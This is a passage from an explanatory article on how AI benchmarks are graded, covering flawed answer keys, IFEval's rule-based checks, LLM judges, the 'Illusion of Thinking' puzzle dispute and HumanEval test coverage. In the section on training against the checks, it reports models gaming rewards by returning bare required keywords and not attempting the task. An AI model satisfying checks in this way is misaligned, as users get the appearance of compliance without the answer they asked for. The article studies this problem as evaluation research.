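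A Stanford team led by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong used statistics and human review to find flawed benchmark questions. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes how they looked for questions that unusually many models failed, had a language model explain what might be wrong, and passed the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

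### Whether corrections change the order of models

Gema and colleagues report that model rankings changed greatly when they removed the faulty questions from MMLU's worst subjects. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth of ten models to joint first. But only 43 virology questions were sound, and all ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly (86% to 93%). Because only three questions separate first place from last, the new ranking is mostly due to chance.

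In their other example, GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% on all 131 questions to 43% on the 83 sound ones. A score of 91% means about 12 wrong answers, so even if all 12 were on sound questions, GPT-4 would still score 86% on them. The 43% must therefore have a cause other than wrong keys, such as a problem with GPT-4's recorded answers.

The Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second on GSM8K after a revision of the benchmark, in which 88 questions were known to be flawed. The flaws included wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, and graders that rejected correct answers because of their format, so some of DeepSeek-R1's rise may be due to a better grader. Models often format answers differently, so this kind of error can hurt one model much more than another.

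*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a medical audit from November 2026, found almost no change. It tested twelve models from six companies on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks, two of which come from licensing or entrance exams. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same wrong option. One question asks whether a standard disability index is by itself an adequate measure of how stroke patients recover. The keyed answer is yes, but every model answered no. Other questions had garbled options.

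The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the twelve models tested, audit the answer keys for the hardest questions. It flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed, and for 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that the two DeepSeek models, which had tied at 2,671 correct answers, were no longer tied.

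This is expected given the kinds of questions removed. A question that every model misses lowers all the scores equally, so removing 65 of them could not affect the order. Correcting the keys to the 69 questions on which Yue and Vance's twelve models agreed could not affect it either, since that changes all twelve scores by the same amount. In the medical audit, only the other 60 questions, 2% of the set, could reorder the models.

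No doctor checked the auditor's verdicts, and close rankings could still depend on them. Qwen 3.7 Plus led GPT-5.6 Luna by only 14 questions before the audit, so a panel of clinicians that removed a different set of disputed questions might put GPT-5.6 Luna first.

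## IFEval and answer matching: correctness reduced to a written rule

A benchmark needs no answer key if the task is to obey an instruction that a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built IFEval on this idea in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts asks for a piece of writing and adds one or more checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The rule is the reference, as in the earlier word-count example. Many other benchmarks use a rule only to compare the model's final answer with a stored one.

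### What IFEval checks

IFEval has 25 types of instruction in nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Put the whole output in JSON, a data format |
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Length | 4 | Answer with at most a set number of words |
| Upper and lower case | 3 | Write only in capital letters |
| Required content | 2 | Add a postscript |
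| Combination | 2 | Give two responses, separated by six asterisks |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Language | 1 | Reply only in a given language |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Random combinations of instructions can be impossible to follow, such as writing five paragraphs in under 20 words. The researchers therefore had a language model remove illogical prompts and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited them by hand.

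A model's score can be the share of instructions it follows or the share of prompts on which it follows every instruction. The second score is lower because one missed instruction fails the whole prompt. In late 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and followed every instruction on 76.9% of the prompts.

### One check and its mistakes

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples asks the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A simplified check looks like this:

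```
function check_ending(response, phrase):
    remove any blank space at the end of the response
    if the response ends with the phrase:
        return 1
    otherwise:
        return 0
```

Suppose the user wants to thank a colleague for organising a birthday party. A response with only the postscript passes, even though it contains no email. A warm, complete email fails if the model puts the last sentence in bold, because the asterisks that mark bold text come between the "P.S." and the rest of the phrase.

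IFEval's loose score is meant to prevent the second mistake. The program checks eight versions of the response, which are the original and seven others made by removing the font markers, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. It accepts the response if any version passes, so the bold postscript now counts, though neither score penalises the missing email. But a 55-word reply to a 50-word limit also passes if its first line has at least five words. Loose scoring raised GPT-4's prompt score by only 2.4 points, to 79.3%.

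In return, the evaluator gets a grader that takes very little compute and produces the same result every time for the same response. Anyone who doubts a word count can read the program and run it again. Grading an instruction to write in a funny tone would require human readers or an LLM judge, and the score would depend on which readers or judge the evaluator chose.

The rule can also be very accurate about the narrow thing it checks. *CAPITU* (2026), a similar benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, had a person who could not see the program's verdicts judge whether responses followed their instructions. The person agreed with all 53 of the program's passes but overturned eight of its failures. Five of these were bullet lists that the program rejected for having too few items, because its minimum did not match the wording of the prompt. Since only 53 passes were checked, up to about 5% of the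 program's passes could still be wrong. The person judged only whether the response followed the instruction, so the postscript without an email would have counted as a correct pass.

### Skill on one set of rules and on another

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval. A score that high could mean that models have learned to follow precise instructions in general, or only the 25 kinds that IFEval tests.

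Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while many models, some with only two billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval. But they also chose difficult instructions for IFBench, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so the lower scores partly reflect a harder test.

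Their training experiments distinguish the two explanations better. Adding IFEval's own instruction types to the training data raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench scores. Skill did not fully transfer even within one type of instruction. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on that range.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compares two training sets on a wider range of tests. IFTrain, which Pyatkin and colleagues released alongside IFBench, rewards a model for passing programmatic checks. LIFT-Train asks for a document on a given topic, and an LLM judge also checks whether it covers the required content. The table shows the effect of each on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

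| Benchmark | Score before training | Change with IFTrain, in points | Change with LIFT-Train, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | 27.0% | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each training set mainly improved scores on tests that resemble it. Training on IFTrain raised IFBench scores by 16 points even though the two share no instruction types, which shows that practice on varied programmatic checks carries over to new ones. It did not carry over to AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which also test whether the response has the right content. LIFT-Train barely helped on those benchmarks either, and the changes on both are small enough to be noise.

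Dong and colleagues kept IFEval's instruction types but wrote ten close variants of each prompt, for example by rephrasing it or changing a word limit, and gave credit only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%, and the score of the smallest model tested dropped by 61.8%. Much of such a drop comes from requiring ten passes. A model that passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, presumably because its failures clustered on certain prompts. Gemma 3 27B's rise from 17th on IFEval to 7th on the stricter test is harder to explain by the ten-pass requirement alone.

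### What happens when models train on the checks

These checks are easy to run, which makes them attractive as a training reward, but a model can learn to satisfy them without answering well. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum while the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some responses were little more than the required keywords. Pyatkin and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit and required certain words in the answer. The model kept repeating those words in bold and did not attempt the problem.

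A benchmark can add conditions to catch such responses. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes an IFEval-style test that gives zero to incoherent, repetitive or wrong-language responses, however many explicit instructions they follow. Goldstein and colleagues base most of the score on required content, and responses did not collapse in this way when they trained on that score. But checking content reintroduces the kind of grader that IFEval was designed to avoid. Goldstein and colleagues' LLM judge scored 0.73 against human annotations on F1, which combines false acceptances and false rejections and has a maximum of 1.

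### One half, written three ways

Rules that compare mathematical answers can reject a correct answer because of its form, as with 1/2 and 0.5 earlier. Suppose the key is 1/2 and a model answers the question correctly three times.

| Model's answer | Rule 1: same characters as the key | Rule 2: same value after conversion to a number |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.5 | Rejected | Accepted |
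| one half | Rejected | Rejected |

All of the model's answers are correct, but it scores 33% under the first rule and 67% under the second. The evaluator could add a list of number words, but would then also need to allow for "a half" and "50%".

More tolerant rules can also accept wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) audits four programs that compare mathematical answers. One of them checks for identical characters, then for numbers within 0.01% of each other, then for algebraic equivalence. The 0.01% tolerance allows for rounding, but if the key is 12,346, the program also accepts 12,345, which is wrong if the question asks for an exact count. In the audit, the four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers, so a model's score can depend heavily on which program the evaluator uses.

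Rules generally reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86% to 93% of all correct answers. Ignoring the few false acceptances, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score between 77% and 84%. On general science questions, the rules accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers, so a model with the same true accuracy would score between 32% and 52%.

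### Failing to find the answer and failing to match it

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured these losses for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. A program searched for that phrase and compared what followed with the key. For comparison, a larger language model judged each full response against the key. People who checked a sample of 3,212 responses agreed with its verdicts 97.5% of the time.

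The program can fail to find the answer, or it can find the answer but fail to match it to the key. The table shows the average effect on four models, in points of accuracy and places in the ranking of 36.

| Model | Type of benchmark | Change in accuracy | Answer not found | Answer not matched | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
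| Qwen3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | Down 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |

Llama usually left out the required phrase on mathematics questions. Gemma 3 27B always included it when answering from a passage, but often wrote so much after it that the text no longer resembled the answer key. It still kept roughly the same rank because the other models' scores fell about as much. Qwen fell nearly 18 places on multiple-choice questions because many other models' scores hardly fell at all.

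Following a format is a useful skill, and IFEval tests it. But when a mathematics benchmark requires a particular answer format, models that solve the problem and format the answer differently get lower scores.

The researchers' alternative is a small model with 210 million parameters, trained on about a million of the larger model's verdicts. Its verdicts matched the larger model's on 93.7% of answers to the MATH benchmark, compared with 73.3% for the rule. On AIME 2025, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, the rule did almost as well, at 91.6% against 92.5%. The larger model also supplied the test labels, so copying its mistakes raises the small model's score. The human check suggests that such mistakes are rare.

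### Letting a language model compare the answers

Multiple choice avoids the matching problem by reducing every answer to a letter, but the options can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It chose correctly on 41% of MMLU-Pro's questions, where guessing among up to ten options would give about 10%.

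They propose removing the options and letting the model answer freely. A second model then sees the question, the answer and the reference, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is an easier task than judging correctness without a reference. On hard MATH problems, they compared each method's verdicts with those of a rule-based checker, using Scott's pi, a measure of agreement similar to kappa:

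| Method | Agreement with the rule-based checker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, comparing with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, comparing with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, judging without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the reference therefore did much better than a huge one without it. This test treats a rule as the ground truth, so it cannot show whether a model matches answers better than the rule does. To test that, the researchers graded free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand. Recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. The ranking of several models also changed when free-form answers replaced multiple choice.

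### Omni-MATH-2: two judges, two rankings

A language model can also match answers poorly. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems, to make Omni-MATH-2. They set aside 247 problems that could not be graded properly by comparison with a stored answer. Some of these asked for an estimate and gave points based on how close it was. One of GPT-5's estimates deserved 18.44 out of 20 points under the problem's scoring rule, but the judge model marked it wrong because it was not identical to the reference.

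The researchers then had five models solve the remaining 4,181 problems and graded the answers twice, once with Omni-Judge, the language model released with the original benchmark, and once with GPT-5 mini. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini changed the ranking and moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge's scores ranged from 12 points below GPT-5 mini's to 4 points above, depending on the model being graded.

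To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 answers by GPT-5 on which the judges disagreed. They found 14 faulty problems or reference answers. In the other cases, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to see that two expressions were equal. Some were easy, such as a fraction that the model had not simplified in the same way as the key. Others were hard. One reference answer was the sum

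$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(n+1-i,\; 2i-1)$$

and GPT-5 answered $n(n+1)/3$, rounded up to a whole number. For $n = 4$, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. The two are equal for every $n$, but showing this takes a proof. A judge that cannot follow the proof will penalise the models that simplify their answers furthest.

A stronger judge does not correct errors in the answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The key lists four pairs but omits others, such as 9 and 2, where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct. Like the earlier audits of disputed labels, this audit would miss any errors that both judges made.

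### Why AgentJudgeBench kept a rule

The results so far favour a capable language model over a rule for comparing answers, but an evaluator who wants to test the judges themselves has a reason to prefer the rule. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied how well six LLM judges grade tool calls, which are an AI agent's requests to run particular software functions. If another language model supplied the reference verdicts, the researchers would have to establish its reliability first, and people could not have graded all 321,648 evaluations. The researchers therefore wrote a program that compares an agent's calls with a stored correct sequence and gives separate scores for the choice of tools, the names of the arguments, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request.

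Human annotators reviewed the program's scores on 120 of the harder tasks and agreed with 92.7% of them. Agreement was above 97% for order and coverage, but only 82.5% for arguments. Most disagreements about arguments arose because the program deducts credit for extra arguments, even when the tool allows them. Each task had only one reviewer, who saw the program's score before judging it, which may have raised the agreement rate.

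A strict rule can also count a harmless choice as an error. In one task, the user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 looks unusual. The stored sequence is to check the time of the purchase, then check the amount, and then combine the results. The agent checked the amount first. Neither check depends on the other, but only the third call was in the expected position, so the program gave a score of 0.33 for order. The LLM judge QwQ-32B gave full marks.

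Such details could affect which judge looks best. QwQ-32B agreed with the program most often on the 120 tasks, but GPT-OSS-120B came first when the researchers used the annotators' verdicts wherever they disagreed with the program. The second ranking needs checking because the annotators changed only 35 of 480 scores. That could lower a judge's agreement by at most 7.3 points, but the paper reports drops of up to 10.2.

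Because the rule is explicit, the researchers could calculate how much its treatment of extra arguments mattered. Only 0.83% of all tool calls had extra arguments but no other argument errors. Giving these calls full credit changed each judge's agreement with the program by at most 0.09 points and did not change the judges' ranking. The order score could also be corrected. The benchmark records which calls depend on which, so a revised rule could accept independent calls in any order.

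## The Illusion of Thinking: puzzles graded by a simulator

A puzzle simulator is a program that tracks the state of the puzzle, carries out the model's moves one at a time and checks each against the rules. It needs no stored solution, because any legal sequence that reaches the goal is correct. By contrast, a grader that compares an agent's tool calls with one stored sequence can penalise a harmless change of order.

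*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used simulators to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers reported that accuracy fell to zero on harder puzzles and saw this as a sign of fundamental limits. Critics soon replied that some of the puzzles had no solution.

### Four puzzles and a strict grader

| Puzzle | Task | Size $n$ | Moves in the shortest solution |
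|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | Checkers of each colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly proportional to $n$ |
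| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Blocks | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

The researchers chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty one disk or one pair at a time, and because they hoped to avoid the contamination they suspected in established mathematics benchmarks. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). A script searched each response for a list of moves and passed it to the simulator, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

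The paper's appendix shows a typical mistake. Two actor-agent pairs had to cross a river in a boat that held two people. In the model's solution, the first pair crossed, agent 1 rowed back, and then the second pair crossed. The third crossing broke the rules because it left actor 1 on the far bank with agent 2 while agent 1 was still on the near bank, but the model labeled the solution correct. Sending both agents over on that trip would have worked.

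### The reported collapse

All five reasoning models in the main comparison, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dropped to zero accuracy beyond some puzzle size. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the size where accuracy reached zero they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the standard recursive algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt barely helped.

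The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had rarely seen River Crossing with more than two pairs in its training data.

Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, offers a simpler explanation. Tower of Hanoi has a fixed routine for choosing the next move, while River Crossing requires a search among many possible crossings. Chan, who works at the evaluation group METR, also points out that River Crossing solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia. Models did much better when the prompt used a familiar name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", and they sometimes gave the right answer even though their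 written reasoning had not reached it. This suggests they had memorised a solution. A simulator would still accept that solution, because it checks only whether the moves work.

### Why six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three

According to the paper's main text, the boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones. But a puzzle with $N$ pairs and a boat for $k$ people has a solution only if

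$$k \ge 4 \quad\text{or}\quad N \le 2k - 1,$$

as Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across.

The limit follows from the safety rule. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, because otherwise they would be with someone else's. Each bank then holds only complete pairs. With a boat for three, this has four consequences:

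1. The first trip that puts agents on the far bank carries at most three of them, so at most three pairs are there when it lands.
2. Someone has to row back. Unless all the agents return and the process starts again, exactly one pair must go, which leaves at most two pairs on the far bank.
3. The next trip can bring only one pair, since two pairs need four seats. Another pair then has to row back, so these round trips make no progress.
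4. The remaining agents must therefore all cross together. At most three fit in the boat, and at most two are already across, so the total cannot exceed five.

The same argument gives a limit of three pairs for a boat that holds two. A boat that holds four can take two pairs across and bring one back, so each round trip moves one more pair across and any number can cross. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed these limits before choosing boat sizes for its own River Crossing puzzles.

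If the main text is accurate, every response on six or more pairs scored zero, whatever the model wrote. The appendix raises some doubt because it describes the three-person boat as typical for "larger puzzles (N ≤ 5)". One of Chan's readers took this to mean that six or more pairs had a bigger boat. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading of the appendix, though it contradicts the main text.

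Even so, the impossible puzzles cannot explain where the collapse began, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat. Models were certain to score zero on the larger, impossible puzzles, and including those scores in the graph made the collapse look more complete than the evidence supported.

### Lists that outgrow the output limit

Every Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution, but the list of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. The table compares the length of the list with the 64,000-token limit. Its last column gives $(1 - 1/400)^{2^n - 1}$, the chance of a flawless list for $n$ disks from an imaginary model that makes a random mistake on one move in 400.

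| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of the limit | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 93% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 53% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 8% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | Under 0.01% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | Under 0.01% |

A list of moves for 13 or more disks exceeds the length limit, even if the model writes no reasoning. The solution for 15 disks is about five times the limit. A 10-disk solution fits easily, so the limit cannot directly explain failures at that size.

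Accumulated mistakes could cause a steep drop in accuracy. The imaginary model is equally reliable on every move, yet its accuracy falls from 93% to 8% between five and ten disks, because one mistake fails the whole list of moves. So a steep drop on the graph does not show that a model's reasoning suddenly breaks down at some puzzle size.

Shojaee and colleagues did find a pattern that a constant error rate would not produce. Models sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 8 disks but made their first mistake before move 50 with 15. Chan's attempt to reproduce the results may explain why. With 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote an incorrect list of moves without working through it. Chan thinks the shorter reasoning on large puzzles shows good judgement, since a person would also write a program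 instead of listing a thousand moves. But the model still gave an incorrect list to a user who had asked for a correct one.

### Which of Lawsen's claims held up

Lawsen's comment became the best-known reply to the Apple paper. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he treats the episode as one more reason to think that Apple's conclusions still stand.

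Some of the comment's claims do not depend on its author's intentions. The limit on River Crossing is a mathematical result that anyone can check, and move lists for 13 or more disks exceed 64,000 tokens. Lawsen is also right that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is computationally much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder task than the grading required.

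The claim that output limits caused the collapse is much weaker. The first version of the comment assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and acknowledges that most models failed before nine. It then argues that the models stopped early by choice, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That explains some unfinished lists, but a list containing an illegal move is still an error.

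Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This result is compatible with Apple's, because a model can reproduce a famous program without being able to carry out the steps itself. Shojaee and colleagues had put the algorithm in the prompt, and the models still made mistakes executing it. An evaluator could reasonably accept a program as evidence that a model understands the method, but would need the list of moves to test whether it can follow a procedure for a thousand steps.

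Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) also argue, in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, that experimental artefacts confound Apple's conclusion. Better evidence came from rerunning the puzzles.

### The rerun with solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, with 2 to 100 pairs and ten attempts at each setting. The model easily solved the puzzles with boats that held two or four, including one with 100 pairs. It succeeded least often and used the most tokens on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

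The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, the model only has to send two pairs over and one pair back until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Five pairs with a boat for three need far fewer crossings, but very few sequences work, and the model has to find one. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even among solvable puzzles.

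The paper's abstract attributes the original River Crossing failures to unsolvable puzzles. That explanation is too broad, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on the solvable three-pair puzzle, and the rerun tested a different model. The discussion section also describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat as easier than those with five pairs, although they have no solution under the paper's own solvability condition.

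Tower of Hanoi remained difficult even when the researchers avoided long outputs by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output length was not the main obstacle. Small mistakes could still add up, however, because splitting the list does not reduce the total number of moves. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks. In most attempts they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

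Later work mostly agrees on the size at which single models fail. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only Tower of Hanoi, because every size has a solution, and found a limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 when they wrote the whole list of moves at once. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) attributes such failures to the models' small but persistent tendency to make mistakes. It reports that a system built from language models can avoid mistakes for a million steps, about the length of the 20-disk solution. These results come from 2025 models, so the exact limits are out of date, but they show that at least part of the original collapse was real.

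### Five outcomes and two scores

The problems came from turning the simulators' judgements about individual moves into a score, though the judgements themselves were not in dispute. A response could end in at least five ways, and four of them scored zero.

| Response | What the simulator can establish | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A legal list that reaches the goal | The puzzle is solved | 1 |
| A list with an illegal move | Which move broke which rule | 0 |
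| A legal list that stops early | The goal is not reached | 0 |
| A correct program or description of the method, without a list | Nothing, as there are no moves to run | 0 |
| A correct explanation that the puzzle has no solution | Nothing, as there are no moves to run | 0 |

Only the illegal move is clear evidence of a mistake in solving the puzzle. The early stop and the missing list may be failures to follow instructions, or they may come from a limit the evaluator set. The last response is correct, so giving it a zero is a false rejection. Shojaee and colleagues recorded the position and type of the first illegal move, so they could have reported some of these outcomes separately.

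Builders can also detect impossible puzzles before testing any model. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) counts $2^{2n+1}$ possible arrangements for $n$ pairs, since each person and the boat can be on either bank. For six pairs that is 8,192, few enough for a program to search completely and quickly. The search would use the same rules as the simulator, but running the simulator on one list of moves only shows whether that list works. Showing that no list works requires an exhaustive search or a proof.

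## HumanEval, text-to-SQL and Lean: answers checked by running them

Evaluators have to write a new simulator for every puzzle, but they can use existing software to check computer programs (the Python interpreter), database queries (a database engine) and formal proofs (the proof assistant Lean). All three tools make very few mistakes, but each checks something narrower than whether the model's answer is correct.

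| Machine | What a pass establishes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | The function returned the expected outputs for the test inputs | The task description, the inputs and the expected outputs |
| Database engine | The model's query and the stored query returned the same table | The question, the stored query and the data |
| Lean | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement |

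### HumanEval: a function and a handful of tests

HumanEval has 164 Python tasks. Each gives the model the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest. The evaluator's software runs the finished function on each test input and compares the result with the expected output. The model gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

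Two different programs can both be correct, so comparing the model's code with a stored solution would reject many correct answers. Running the code on tests avoids this, but the tests cover only the inputs someone thought of. HumanEval averages 9.6 tests per task, or 7.3 without four tasks that use over a hundred random inputs each. Later benchmarks such as SWE-bench take their tests from real software projects.

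One HumanEval task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer worked roughly like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function finds the shared elements and sorts them correctly, but its last line turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, and Python sets have no guaranteed order. The table's first three rows are original HumanEval tests, and researchers added the last one later.

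| First list | Second list | Correct result | ChatGPT's function returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The function passes the first three tests by luck. The standard version of Python keeps a small set in eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by eight. So 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, but 8 has a remainder of zero and comes out before 1 and 6. All three original tests have an 8 in the first list, but none has it in both lists.

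### EvalPlus: hundreds of extra tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus to find such failures. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution, a human-written program stored with each task, and proposes about 30 inputs that might cause trouble.
2. A program makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more.
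3. Hand-written conditions, which 83 of the tasks needed, remove inputs that the function was never meant to handle.
4. The reference solution runs on each remaining input, and its output becomes the expected output.

The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task. Nearly all of the 26 models scored lower on it than on HumanEval. The table shows four of them, each scored on one program per task.

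| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4 lost credit on 20 tasks. About one in seven of the programs that had passed the original tests was therefore a false acceptance.

The two open models overtook ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues present this as a corrected ranking. But WizardCoder leads by only two tasks and Phind by six. When the researchers averaged each model's results over many randomly sampled programs per task, Phind was ahead of ChatGPT under both sets of tests and WizardCoder was behind under both. The lower scores are therefore much better established than the change in order.

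The choice of tests can matter more than their number, because tests can exercise every part of a correct program and still miss the mistakes that models make. Liu and colleagues also evaluated GPT-4 on small test sets. One had about 11 tests per task, enough to run every branch of the reference solution that the full set runs, and GPT-4 scored 86.0%. Another had about 14 tests per task, chosen because they had caught other models' wrong programs, and GPT-4 scored 78.7%, close to its score on the full set.

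EvalPlus also depends more heavily on the reference solutions, because they supply all the new expected outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote them all and compared the new versions with the originals. They found defects in 18 of the 164 originals. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of them was supposed to check whether a date is valid. To enforce the limit for 30-day months, it rejected any date that met this condition:

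```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

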